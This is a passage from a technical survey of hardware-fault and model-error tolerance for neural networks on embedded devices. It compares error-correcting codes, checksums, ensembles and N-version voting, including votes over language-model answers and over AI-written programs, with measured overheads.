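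Range limits do not detect errors within the normal range, so they are of little use in most networks on microcontrollers. Sharif and colleagues point out that activations in 8-bit networks already span the whole range from −128 to 127, so a corrupted value still falls within it.

### Retraining and rebuilding weights

Fault-aware training injects faults while the network learns, so its weights adjust to tolerate them. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) combined this training with changes to the network's design, which made networks up to ten times as reliable under transient faults with no extra work during inference.

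Engineers can handle permanent faults by retraining a network to work around a chip's known defects. *eFAT* (2023) measures how well a network tolerates different fault rates after different amounts of retraining, then uses the results to determine how much retraining is needed to reach a chosen accuracy.

Neither form of training lets the device detect a fault. Cano-Páez and colleagues add that retraining takes energy and can lower accuracy on fault-free hardware. It also changes a network that may already have passed its safety tests.

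Another method calculates damaged weights from known inputs and outputs. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 5. For the test inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), its outputs should be 8 and 13. If a fault changes the second weight to −123, the first test gives −120 instead of 8. The device then solves two equations:

w₁ + w₂ = 8 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 13

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 5. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) applies this idea to whole layers. It generates the test inputs from a stored starting number, but the expected outputs take up space in reliable storage.

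MILR can repair any number of wrong weights in a fully connected layer, as long as no other layer between the same two stored reference points is damaged. It can repair only a limited number in large convolutional layers. At a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a small photograph classifier kept 80 per cent of its normal accuracy with MILR, 17 per cent with ECC and 100 per cent with both.

MILR's stored data took up 54 to 102 per cent as much space as a complete backup of the weights, and each check took about as long as one inference. On most small devices, a backup with a checksum for each layer is therefore simpler and uses similar resources. Ponader and colleagues designed MILR mainly for encrypted memory, where decryption can turn one flipped bit into more errors than ECC can repair.

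### A small network that reads the scores

Cano-Páez and colleagues train a small second network to detect when a fault has changed the main network's answer. Their method, ESupNNet, uses only the main network's output scores. In their example, a damaged network classifies a handwritten 5 as a 7, but its score for 6 is among the highest. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, so the scores do not fit the label.

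The supervising network learns from scores produced with and without injected faults. It adds only 0.3 to 1.1 per cent to the parameter count and leaves the main network unchanged. Across five image classifiers, the supervising network detected 91 to 95 per cent of the wrong labels caused by single bit flips in weights and other parameters, but it also raised false alarms for 2.6 to 12 per cent of the correct labels.

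At 30 images per second, these rates would produce about 0.8 to 3.6 false alarms a second. A harmful bit flip might occur once in several months, so almost every alarm would be false. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the inference after an alarm, but a small device could not do this every second. It could instead count alarms over many images and reload the weights only when alarms become unusually frequent.

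The tests also used only images that the fault-free network classified correctly, so the false-alarm rates do not include ordinary model errors. The method worked less consistently when many bits flipped. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, measured accuracy fell by 16 percentage points for one of the five classifiers, EfficientNetV2, but by only 4 points for another.

A checker network can also assess whether a known error matters. In *A Neural Network Based Fault Management Scheme for Reliable Image Processing*, Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues run conventional satellite image software twice. If the results differ substantially, a neural network classifies the image as usable or unusable, and the software repeats the work only for unusable images. Compared with repeating the work after every mismatch, this saved 15 per cent of the time in one application and 35 per cent in another. The scheme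 still needs two copies of the main calculation.

### Covering weights, arithmetic and control logic

| Method | Protected part | Detects or corrects | Overhead | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyML checks | Arithmetic and some control flow | Detects | 10.5 to 24.6% more running time, under 5% more memory | No |
| Flash-ABFT | Arithmetic in attention layers | Detects | Up to 5.3% more area, under 1.9% more energy | No |
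| Standard ECC | Stored weights | Corrects one flip per word, detects two | 12.5% more weight storage | No |
| Hidden ECC | Stored weights | Corrects one flip per word, detects two | No extra storage, small circuit change | Yes |
| Maintaining Sanity | Weights, arithmetic and activations | Corrects | 135% more running time, 0.5 to 9% more parameters | No |
| Range limits (Ranger) | Activations with very large errors | Limits the damage | About 0.5% more running time | No |
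| Fault-aware training | The network's general tolerance | Neither | None during inference | Yes |
| MILR | Stored weights | Detects and corrects | 54 to 102% of a backup's storage, about one inference per check | No |
| ESupNNet | Labels affected by corrupted weights | Detects | 0.3 to 1.1% more parameters | Only the supervising network |

On a microcontroller, three methods together cover most hardware faults. ECC repairs flipped weights, the TinyML checks detect arithmetic errors and some control errors, and a watchdog timer restarts the device if the program crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. If the memory has no ECC, the device can detect a flipped weight by comparing sums of the weights with sums stored in advance, then reload the correct values from a protected backup.

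On a dedicated accelerator, error-correcting codes (ECC) can protect the weights and algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) can protect the arithmetic, but the control circuits still need their own protection. Duplicating these circuits is practical because they are usually much smaller than the arithmetic units and memory.

Based on these measurements, the microcontroller combination would add about 12.5 per cent to weight storage and at most 25 per cent to running time. TMR adds about 200 per cent to both if the copies run one after another and each has its own weights. The combined coverage is less certain because these figures come from separate tests.

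When the checks find an arithmetic error, the device also needs time to repeat at least the affected layer. MobileNet v2 already takes 23 of the 33 milliseconds between images on the STM32N6. If the checks added 25 per cent to that, about 4 milliseconds would remain, enough to repeat a short layer but not the whole inference. The checks are enough for a device that can skip one image, but a device that needs every answer on time may still need three copies on separate hardware.

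## Can different networks outvote one another's mistakes?

Extra copies, checksums and error-correcting codes can at best restore a network to its trained state, so the car in the earlier example still reads the level-crossing sign as road works. To correct such a model error by voting, a device needs different versions of the network that make mistakes on different inputs.

### N-version programming

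Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this method for ordinary software in 1978 and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs them all and takes a vote on their outputs. If the programs fail independently, the formula for three copies applies to bugs as well as hardware faults.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 tests each, the programs all processed the same million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of these inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Most of the programs were very reliable,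 but the programmers tended to make mistakes in the same geometric calculations.

### Why some inputs defeat every version

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

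The first term is how often versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Versions can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers never communicated.

Suppose 95 per cent of images are easy and 5 per cent are hard, and that 2 per cent of networks misread each easy image and 70 per cent misread each hard one. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

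| Networks voting | Mixed difficulty | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 0% |

A majority vote among three networks is almost never wrong on an easy image. On a hard image, the vote has a 78 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 70 per cent for a single network. Adding more networks eventually makes the vote right on every easy image and wrong on every hard one. Three networks work best in this example. The calculation assumes that networks that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. In a classifier with 43 labels, they may choose different wrong labels, and the voter can then withhold its answer.

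Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, A and B. The chance that both fail becomes E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Fog, for instance, hinders a camera much more than radar. By this reasoning, a designer gains more from a second method with different weak spots than from more versions built the same way.

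### From programs to neural networks

Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon applied the idea to neural networks in their 1990 paper *Neural Network Ensembles*. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different networks. Hansen and Salamon argued that these networks make mistakes on different parts of the input space, so a vote among them should be wrong less often than any one of them. Making another version then takes another training run instead of another team of programmers. But networks with the same design and training data also have trouble with many of the same inputs, such as blurred photographs.

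PolygraphMR, which Latifi (2023), in *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems*, describes, tries to make image classifiers differ more by changing what they see. It has three layers:

- A set of preprocessors alters the image, for example by adjusting its contrast or scaling it to 80 per cent.
- A separate network classifies each altered image.
- A decision engine compares the predictions, then gives a final answer or marks it as unreliable.

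PolygraphMR detected up to half of the wrong answers while keeping the original network's accuracy. Checking a single network's confidence works less well, because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. PolygraphMR's gain comes from detecting errors, so the device still needs a safe fallback for when it has no reliable answer.

Latifi's related design for object detectors, SoftFusion, uses one network and several altered versions of each image. The detectors in that study had completely missed nearly 40 per cent of objects. Combining the detections from the altered images raised average precision by 3.45 per cent and added less than 25 per cent to the running time. The added time is small because the processor handles the images as one batch, but this requires spare capacity that a small device may not have.

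### Damaged networks in a simulated car

Versions can also outvote a network damaged by a fault or an attack. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024) with a simulated car that followed another vehicle along a single lane. The car used small, medium and large versions of the object detector YOLOv5. To damage a detector, they replaced a weight in a random layer with a random value between −100 and 300. The voter accepted a detection if two versions gave the same label and their boxes overlapped almost completely.

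| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6 or 7 |
| Two damaged | 9 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7 |
| Three damaged | 8 |

The pair with one damaged detector did badly because the car received no detection when the detectors disagreed, so it did not update its speed and ran into the vehicle ahead. A system with two versions needs a safe response to disagreement, such as braking.

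These results apply to damage, not to learned mistakes. Every undamaged detector drove without a collision on its own, so the vote had no model errors to correct, and three identical copies with one damaged would probably have done just as well. The test also covered only a short route on one map.

In a 2025 study, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, added periodic restoration. Every 300 seconds, the system picks one network at random and reloads it from protected storage, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. This takes half a second. The researchers trained three different classifiers on German traffic signs, with accuracies of 92 to 96 per cent. Changing one weight reduced these to between 75 and 77 per cent. They put the results into a mathematical model in which a healthy network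 suffers damage after 1,523 seconds on average. The model gives the probability that the system does not output an error:

| System | Without periodic restoration | With periodic restoration |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two networks | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three networks | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks do better than three because the model does not count a withheld answer as an error. By the study's figures, exactly one of two healthy networks is wrong on about 8 per cent of images, and the pair gives no answer on those images.

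The figures for three networks are probably too high. The model rates three damaged networks at 0.927, above two healthy networks and a damaged one at 0.882, which makes no sense for a majority vote. The formulas for three healthy and three damaged networks appear to contain an extra factor. The general formula that Wen and colleagues quote for the failure probability of three versions with shared errors is

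F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

Here p is the average error rate, 0.063, and α is the share of errors two networks have in common, 0.37. These values give a reliability of 0.947 for three healthy networks, compared with 0.989 in the study, and 0.799 for three damaged ones. With these reliabilities, the result for three networks without periodic restoration falls from 0.903 to about 0.861. With restoration it falls to roughly 0.92, about the same as for a single restored network.

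Restoration therefore helps more than the extra networks do. How much it helps depends on the assumed rate of damage. Harm every 25 minutes implies a determined attack, whereas radiation in low Earth orbit would take months to do similar harm to the example network. The study also tested restoration in the driving simulator and concluded that it can improve safety there.

### Weighting votes by safety

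A plain majority vote treats all mistakes alike, but reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is much worse than confusing two warning signs. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) gave every possible confusion between 43 German signs a severity of 0, 1 or 2, worth 0, 1 and 10 points respectively. A network's risk score is its average number of points per image, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that score.

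AlexNet received a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. If each network voted for a single label, EfficientNetB0 would always win because it has more than half of the total weight. With weighted scores, the system multiplies each network's probability for every label by the network's weight and adds up the results. AlexNet and VGG16 can then outvote EfficientNetB0 when both give the same label a high probability and EfficientNetB0 gives no label a high probability.

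The table shows results on about 6,300 images, half of the test set, with and without an attack. The attack (projected gradient descent) changes the pixels slightly in each of ten steps to increase the network's error.

| System | Accuracy | Severe misreadings | Accuracy under attack | Severe misreadings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.2% | 16 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority of labels | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
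| Weighted labels | 98.2% | 16 | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted scores | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

Without an attack, weighted labels match EfficientNetB0, as the weights imply. They should also match under attack, but weighted labels do better. This suggests that the researchers attacked different images in the two tests. If so, the row for weighted labels is the fairer measure of how EfficientNetB0 would perform alone. Compared with that row, weighted scores reduce severe misreadings from 62 to 48 and raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The gain is modest, and all the systems misread more than a third of the attacked images.

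The majority vote produced 338 severe misreadings, partly because the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, even though AlexNet was the weakest of the three.

In an earlier random split of the same images, with no attack, weighted scores reduced severe misreadings from 17 to 11. Differences of two or six images in 6,300 are too small to show which rule is best in normal driving.

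### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for a set of versions, neither of which depends on a voting rule. For a classifier, coverage is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that every version gets right. In the worked example with easy and hard images, three networks have a coverage of 98.3 per cent and a certainty of 89.5 per cent, and their majority is right on 96.0 per cent of the images.

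For object detection, the measures count objects instead of whole images. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. False detections also count as errors, and the final figures are averages over all images.

Nagao and Machida state that for any voting rule, reliability lies between certainty and coverage. This is true of rules that choose among the versions' answers and keep whatever they all agree on. It is not true of every rule that combines scores, as this invented example of a stop sign shows:

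| Version | Stop | Limit 80 | Road works | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

No version ranks "stop" first, so the image doesn't count toward coverage, but the average gives the right answer. Coverage is therefore not an upper limit for averaging. Certainty is still a lower limit, because a label with the highest score in every version also has the highest average. Other rules can fall below certainty if they sometimes reject an answer that all the versions share, for example after a separate plausibility check.

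Coverage is an upper limit for rules that choose among answers, but a practical voter is unlikely to reach it, because it would have to pick the right version whenever the versions disagree. The gap can be large, as shown by the experiments, which used images from a driving simulator and measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects. RetinaNet, the best of five detectors tested alone, scored 0.588. Only one of 35 combinations of three detectors beat it, with 0.593, and only under the rule that keeps every detection by any version. The combination with the highest coverage, 0.947, scored at most 0.557.

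Coverage is still useful for choosing versions. FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different designs, had 93 per cent coverage as a pair, while two closely related YOLO detectors had 84 per cent. Across the 35 combinations, higher coverage correlated with higher precision (0.72 under the rule that keeps every detection).

More versions did not always help. Four detectors scored 0.609 when at least two had to agree, but adding SSD, the weakest, and requiring three votes lowered the score to 0.559. Giving one detector images from extra cameras to the left and right also lowered the score. With five cameras, it fell from 0.522 to between 0.31 and 0.39, depending on the voting rule, because the outer cameras saw the objects from shifted positions.

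### Several small networks or one larger one

Three versions need about three times the computation of one, which a designer could instead spend on a single larger network. Wen and colleagues argue that a large network is a single point of failure. That is a reason to use redundancy against faults, but it doesn't establish whether three versions or one larger network would make fewer model errors.

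Xiaofang Wang and colleagues found in *Wisdom of Committees* (2022) that two separately trained copies of EfficientNet-B5 classified photographs as accurately as the larger EfficientNet-B7 with a little over half the computation. The pair's weights take up about as much memory as the larger network's. The advantage appeared mainly among large networks, those needing more than roughly 5 billion operations per image, where making a network bigger improves accuracy only slowly for the computation it adds. MobileNet v2 is well below that range, at about 0.3 billion multiply-add operations.

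Gao, Zhang and colleagues replaced a 110-layer ResNet on a programmable chip with an ensemble of smaller ResNets, each with between 20 and 56 layers. Computation in this family is roughly proportional to the number of layers, so networks with 20, 32 and 44 layers together need slightly less than the 110-layer network. The ensemble tolerated injected soft errors with much less overhead than triplicating the large network.

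Other evidence favours a single, larger network. Taiga Abe and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), found that one could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and performance on unfamiliar images. In the earlier NAPER tests, averaging two networks clearly helped only where no larger network would fit on the device.

The networks in published ensembles are also often badly matched. At their usual image size, VGG16 needs about 40 times as many multiply-add operations as EfficientNetB0. The traffic-sign system with weighted scores therefore used most of its computation on VGG16, which was less accurate than the member that needed the least computation. A larger EfficientNet would have been a fairer comparison.

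For a small device where faults are not a concern, the evidence slightly favours using the largest single network that fits. Running several different networks becomes attractive when no larger network is available, or when the device also needs to detect damage and doubtful inputs.

### Voting on a language model's answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses words partly at random. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They asked a model the same question up to 40 times, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Forty answers require generating about 40 times as much text as one, which is a heavy load for a phone.

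All the answers come from one model, so this vote removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and three different wrong answers 20 per cent each, the right answer wins once there are enough votes. If it gives one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, more votes make that answer more certain to win. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) that these effects can combine on a mixture of easy and hard questions, so that accuracy rises and then falls as the number of calls grows, as in the worked example with easy and hard images.

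Asking different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong choices would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

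These findings weaken proposals to make AI safe through consensus. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) suggest that, to tolerate f faulty models, a system should run at least 3f + 1 different AI models for each critical decision and accept an answer only if at least 2f + 1 of them agree. One of their examples is a car in which four modules recognise a plastic bag on the road and outvote a fifth that mistakes it for a person. The same procedure would let four mistaken modules outvote one that correctly sees a person. Byzantine agreement ensures that the healthy modules reach the same decision, but the decision is right only if enough of them are right.

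### Voting on programs that models wrote

A language model can also write several programs in advance, and the device can vote on their outputs. The model runs once, on a server, so the device runs only ordinary code. Three small programs may need very little time or memory. A mistake shared by the programs is a bug that engineers can find and fix before the device goes into use.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test code on their own. They used the original specification and tried each of 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entrance tests. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs.

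At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap, and many programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common bug was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points are almost in a line.

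Voting helped all the same. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and majority votes of three programs failed on 131. The averages hide two very different effects:

- One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures by single programs. The other 47 averaged about 173. Any two better programs outvote this one, so no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs.
- The vote could not correct the circle bug when two of the three programs had it. About 32 per cent of the groups still failed on at least one input, compared with 44 per cent of the single programs.

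More testing would have removed the worst program using fewer resources. A program that fails on about 1 per cent of inputs has a 12 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. About 7,000 tests would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a bug that affects 419 inputs in a million. Using only programs from the best source, OpenAI's Codex, would also have worked, since none of its 11 accepted programs failed on any input.

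Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar conclusion on a broader set of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, and the researchers kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 88 per cent of single programs solved their problem completely, compared with 90 per cent of three-program votes and 91 per cent of five-program votes. Voting achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have given, and only about a quarter when all the programs in a vote came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

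The best pair of models was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the best single model, GPT-OSS. The study left out the largest models of its day, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found more similar errors among more accurate models. However, Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Neither result can safely replace testing the actual versions on the actual task.

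Disagreement between programs is also useful before deployment. Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same underlying mistake. An engineer who runs many generated programs on the same inputs can investigate every disagreement, fix the mistakes and install a single program. The device then gets much of the benefit of different versions without running them all. Bugs that all the programs share cause no disagreement, so finding them still requires tests with known answers.

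## Can redundancy be shared, or switched on only when it is needed?

Hardware faults are rare and most inputs are easy, so when a device runs every copy on every input, much of the extra computation doesn't change the result. The device can avoid some of it by switching redundancy off for less important tasks, repeating a calculation only after a warning sign, or sharing one spare with other devices. These methods all lower average energy use, which determines how long a battery lasts. But meeting a hard deadline depends on the worst-case running time, which often falls much less and sometimes rises.

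### Two halves that can check each other

A satellite's computer may have to avoid debris, where an error could destroy the satellite, and discard cloudy pictures, where an occasional error does little harm. Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka to do both jobs on one accelerator. It is a protected version of NEureka in which the 4-by-4 grid of processing elements splits into two halves.

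In performance mode, the halves work on different tiles, which are small blocks of a layer's output. In redundant mode, both halves compute the same tile, and a circuit compares the results bit by bit before storing them. One half runs a clock cycle behind the other, for the same reason as in delayed lockstep. A processor selects the mode by writing to a register while the accelerator is idle.

Some protection stays on in both modes. The controller always has three copies and a vote, because its signals reach every processing element. It takes up 3.4 times the area of the original controller, but still only about a tenth of the finished accelerator. An ECC adds 7 check bits to every 32 bits of data in memory and on the way to the accelerator. Altogether, Safe-NEureka is 15 per cent larger than NEureka. The table shows its losses compared with NEureka on a typical convolutional layer.

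| Mode | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 5% | 11% |
| Redundant | 48% | 53% |

In simulations with 100,000 random faults per layer type, redundant mode cut the share of injected faults that led to faulty executions from roughly 7 per cent to between 0.20 and 0.25 per cent, a reduction of about 96 per cent. Most of the remaining failures began in the voters or the ECC circuits. The tests did not cover performance mode, so they do not show how well the permanent protection works on its own.

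The average slowdown depends on how much of the work is critical. If a tenth of it is, the measured times for this layer imply that the whole mix takes about 14 per cent longer than on NEureka, compared with 91 per cent longer if everything runs redundantly. Each critical task still takes the full redundant time. A small MobileNet took about 2.9 milliseconds in performance mode and 5.2 in redundant mode, so a critical deadline must allow for 5.2 milliseconds plus recovery from a fault. On the processor cores in *Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, which introduced this approach, switching modes for a critical section adds fewer than 300 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond.

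### Recovery after a mismatch

The comparison does not show which half is wrong, so Safe-NEureka discards both results and computes the tile again. A second address counter stays at the start of each tile until the results match, so the accelerator can restart from there. For a 3-by-3 convolution, the repeat takes 330 clock cycles with up to 32 input channels and 300 more for every further 32. With 256 channels, it takes 2,430 cycles, or 4.9 microseconds. The test layer has eight tiles and takes 39 microseconds, so repeating one tile adds an eighth to the layer's running time.

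The accelerator of Wiese and colleagues instead restarts the whole matrix multiplication when it detects a fault. Of a million injected faults, none produced a wrong result, but about 12.6 per cent caused a restart. In the unprotected version, only 7.1 per cent of faults did any harm, which suggests that many of the restarts were unnecessary. A restart near the end of the job almost doubles the running time.

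Tedeschi and colleagues compared restarting whole layers with repeating single tiles at increasing fault rates. Restarting layers halved the speed at 2,000 faults per second, while repeating tiles did so only at a million. Natural fault rates are far below both figures, so repeating tiles saves almost no time on average. Its main advantage is a short, predictable delay that a designer can allow for when setting the deadline. A permanent defect in one half would cause a mismatch after every attempt, so the system also needs a limit on retries.

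Faster recovery is not always worth the extra circuit area. In *Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, dedicated circuits recover in 24 cycles but enlarge the cluster by about 9 per cent. Software recovery takes 363 cycles, which is still less than a microsecond, and enlarges the cluster by 1.3 per cent.

### Choosing the protection for each input

A device can also adjust its protection from one image to the next. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* adds a small network that predicts which layers are vulnerable from the image and the weights. The device then runs strict checksum tests (ABFT) on those layers only. This added 42 per cent fewer operations than protecting a fixed selection of layers, with no loss of reliability.

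The saving in total running time is smaller, because checksums add little time. For the object detector YOLOv3, checking everything added 1.62 milliseconds to an inference of 11.65 milliseconds. The adaptive method added 0.88 milliseconds, including 0.31 for the predictor, so the total fell by 5.6 per cent. If the predictor judged every layer vulnerable, the method would add about 1.93 milliseconds, more than checking everything without a predictor.

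The method suits large networks better than small ones. For LeNet, a small network, the predictor needs almost a third as many multiply-add operations as the network it protects. The predictor can also misclassify a vulnerable input as safe, and the device then gives that input too little protection.

### Repeating the work after a warning

Conditional repetition starts with one run and adds others only if something looks wrong. If the first run and its check cost C₁, and a share p of inputs triggers extra work that costs C₂, the average cost per input is

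C₁ + p × C₂

If a check that takes almost no compute triggers two more runs of the network on 10 per cent of inputs, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 runs per input, but the worst case is still three.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* gives realistic times for a car that must classify a camera image every 33 milliseconds. One inference with YOLOv5 takes 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves 7.5 milliseconds, enough for a check but not for a second inference. The table applies several rules to these times, ignoring the time for checking and voting.

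| Rule | Average runs | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one run | 1 | 25.5 ms | 25.5 ms |
| One run, then two more for 10% of images | 1.2 | 30.6 ms | 76.5 ms |
| Two runs, then a third after a mismatch | Just over 2 | 51 ms | 76.5 ms |
| Always three runs | 3 | 76.5 ms | 76.5 ms |

The 1.2-run rule meets the 33-millisecond limit on average but misses it for every tenth image. After each miss, the processor is 43.5 milliseconds behind and needs about six ordinary images to catch up. Difficult images tend to come one after another, for example in fog, so the delay can keep growing.

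NAPER's scheduler avoids delays by adding its second network only when both should finish in time, but a difficult image may not get the extra run. A device with a hard deadline has to reserve time for all three runs. It can still save energy, because the processor can sleep or do less urgent work during any reserved time it doesn't need.

### Cascades and confident mistakes

In a cascade, the extra runs use different networks. The device runs a small network and accepts its answer if the confidence, usually the probability of the top label, is above a threshold. Otherwise it runs a larger network. The cascades in *Wisdom of Committees* average the predictions of all the networks used so far, so an image that reaches the last network gets the same answer as from a full ensemble. PolygraphMR can also activate its networks in stages.

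Two networks are often enough for a cascade. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) cites a comparison in which adding a third brought only a marginal improvement and made the system more complex. A cascade saves time and energy but not storage, since the device must store every network. *Learning to Cascade* (2021) describes an alternative that uses a single network with several exits. Easy images leave at an early exit, and harder ones continue through the remaining layers without repeating earlier computation.

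A cascade cannot correct an answer that is wrong but confident, because only uncertain images go to the second network. Suppose the first network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images and passes on 100 uncertain ones. If those 100 include 20 of the mistakes, the other 30 remain even if the second network is perfect. Raising the confidence threshold catches more mistakes but makes the second network run more often. *Learning to Cascade* therefore calibrates the confidence scores to better reflect how often the first network is right.

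Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of a hardware fault. A flipped exponent bit can make one score enormous, which pushes its probability close to 100 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues caught most harmful faults by repeating the computation when the top scores were close, but they tested 8-bit activations, in which a single flip has a limited effect. For floating-point networks, a range check or checksum is a better trigger for repeating the computation.

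### Successive video frames as near-copies

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures almost the same scene from one frame to the next, so a device can compare its answers over time without running the network twice on any frame. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) takes a majority vote over 50 frames, which filters out isolated mistakes caused by blur or poor light.

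The vote needs almost no extra computation but delays the answer. After a sudden change, 26 of the 50 frames must show the new scene before the majority changes. At 30 frames per second, this takes almost 0.9 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 12 metres in that time. A three-frame vote needs only two new frames, but it removes only errors that last for a single frame.

Some errors last for several frames. In simulated driving tests, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that one fault could cause wrong classifications in up to eight consecutive frames, or about a second at that system's frame rate. A flipped bit in a weight can affect every frame until the device reloads that weight. Outputs can also differ between frames when nothing is broken. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Thiruvathukal, 2022) found that object detectors' frame-to-frame consistency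 ranged from 83.2 to 97.1 per cent, depending on the video collection. A system that treated every disagreement between frames as a fault would raise many false alarms.

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues compare driving commands instead of labels. Two copies of the driving software share one processor and take alternate frames. If their brake, throttle or steering commands differ too much over a short period, the system raises an alarm and hands control to a backup.

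Because the frames differ, this arrangement can also detect permanent faults, which plain repetition on one processor misses. In a collection of real driving videos, objects typically moved by only about 5 pixels from one frame to the next, but half of all pixels changed in at least 8 of their 24 bits. The same defect therefore tends to corrupt the two copies' calculations differently.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with three dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in. The results for faults in the graphics processor were:

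| System | Share of hazards detected | Share of alarms that were real hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, checked for sudden changes | 52% | 17% |
| Two copies on separate processors, same frames | 84% | 18% |
| Two copies on one processor, alternate frames | 87% | 87% |

The duplicated system raised many alarms about faults that would not have endangered the car. Comparing every instruction would have detected more faults, but Jha and colleagues considered the overhead too high. Their own method missed 4 hazards in 3,189 runs, which looks better than the 87 per cent detection rate mainly because few of the injected faults were dangerous.

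Alternating frames between the two copies doubled memory use but raised the graphics processor's load only from 14 to 15 per cent. The time to process a frame stays the same, but each copy receives frames half as often, so in the worst case the system reacts more slowly. The lower rate had no harmful effect at the simulator's 40 frames per second but could matter with a slower camera.

### One spare for several devices

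Several small devices can split a network that is too large for any one of them, but the result then depends on every device. Duplicating every device doubles the hardware. Coded computation instead adds a parity worker, a device that computes a combination of the others' results.

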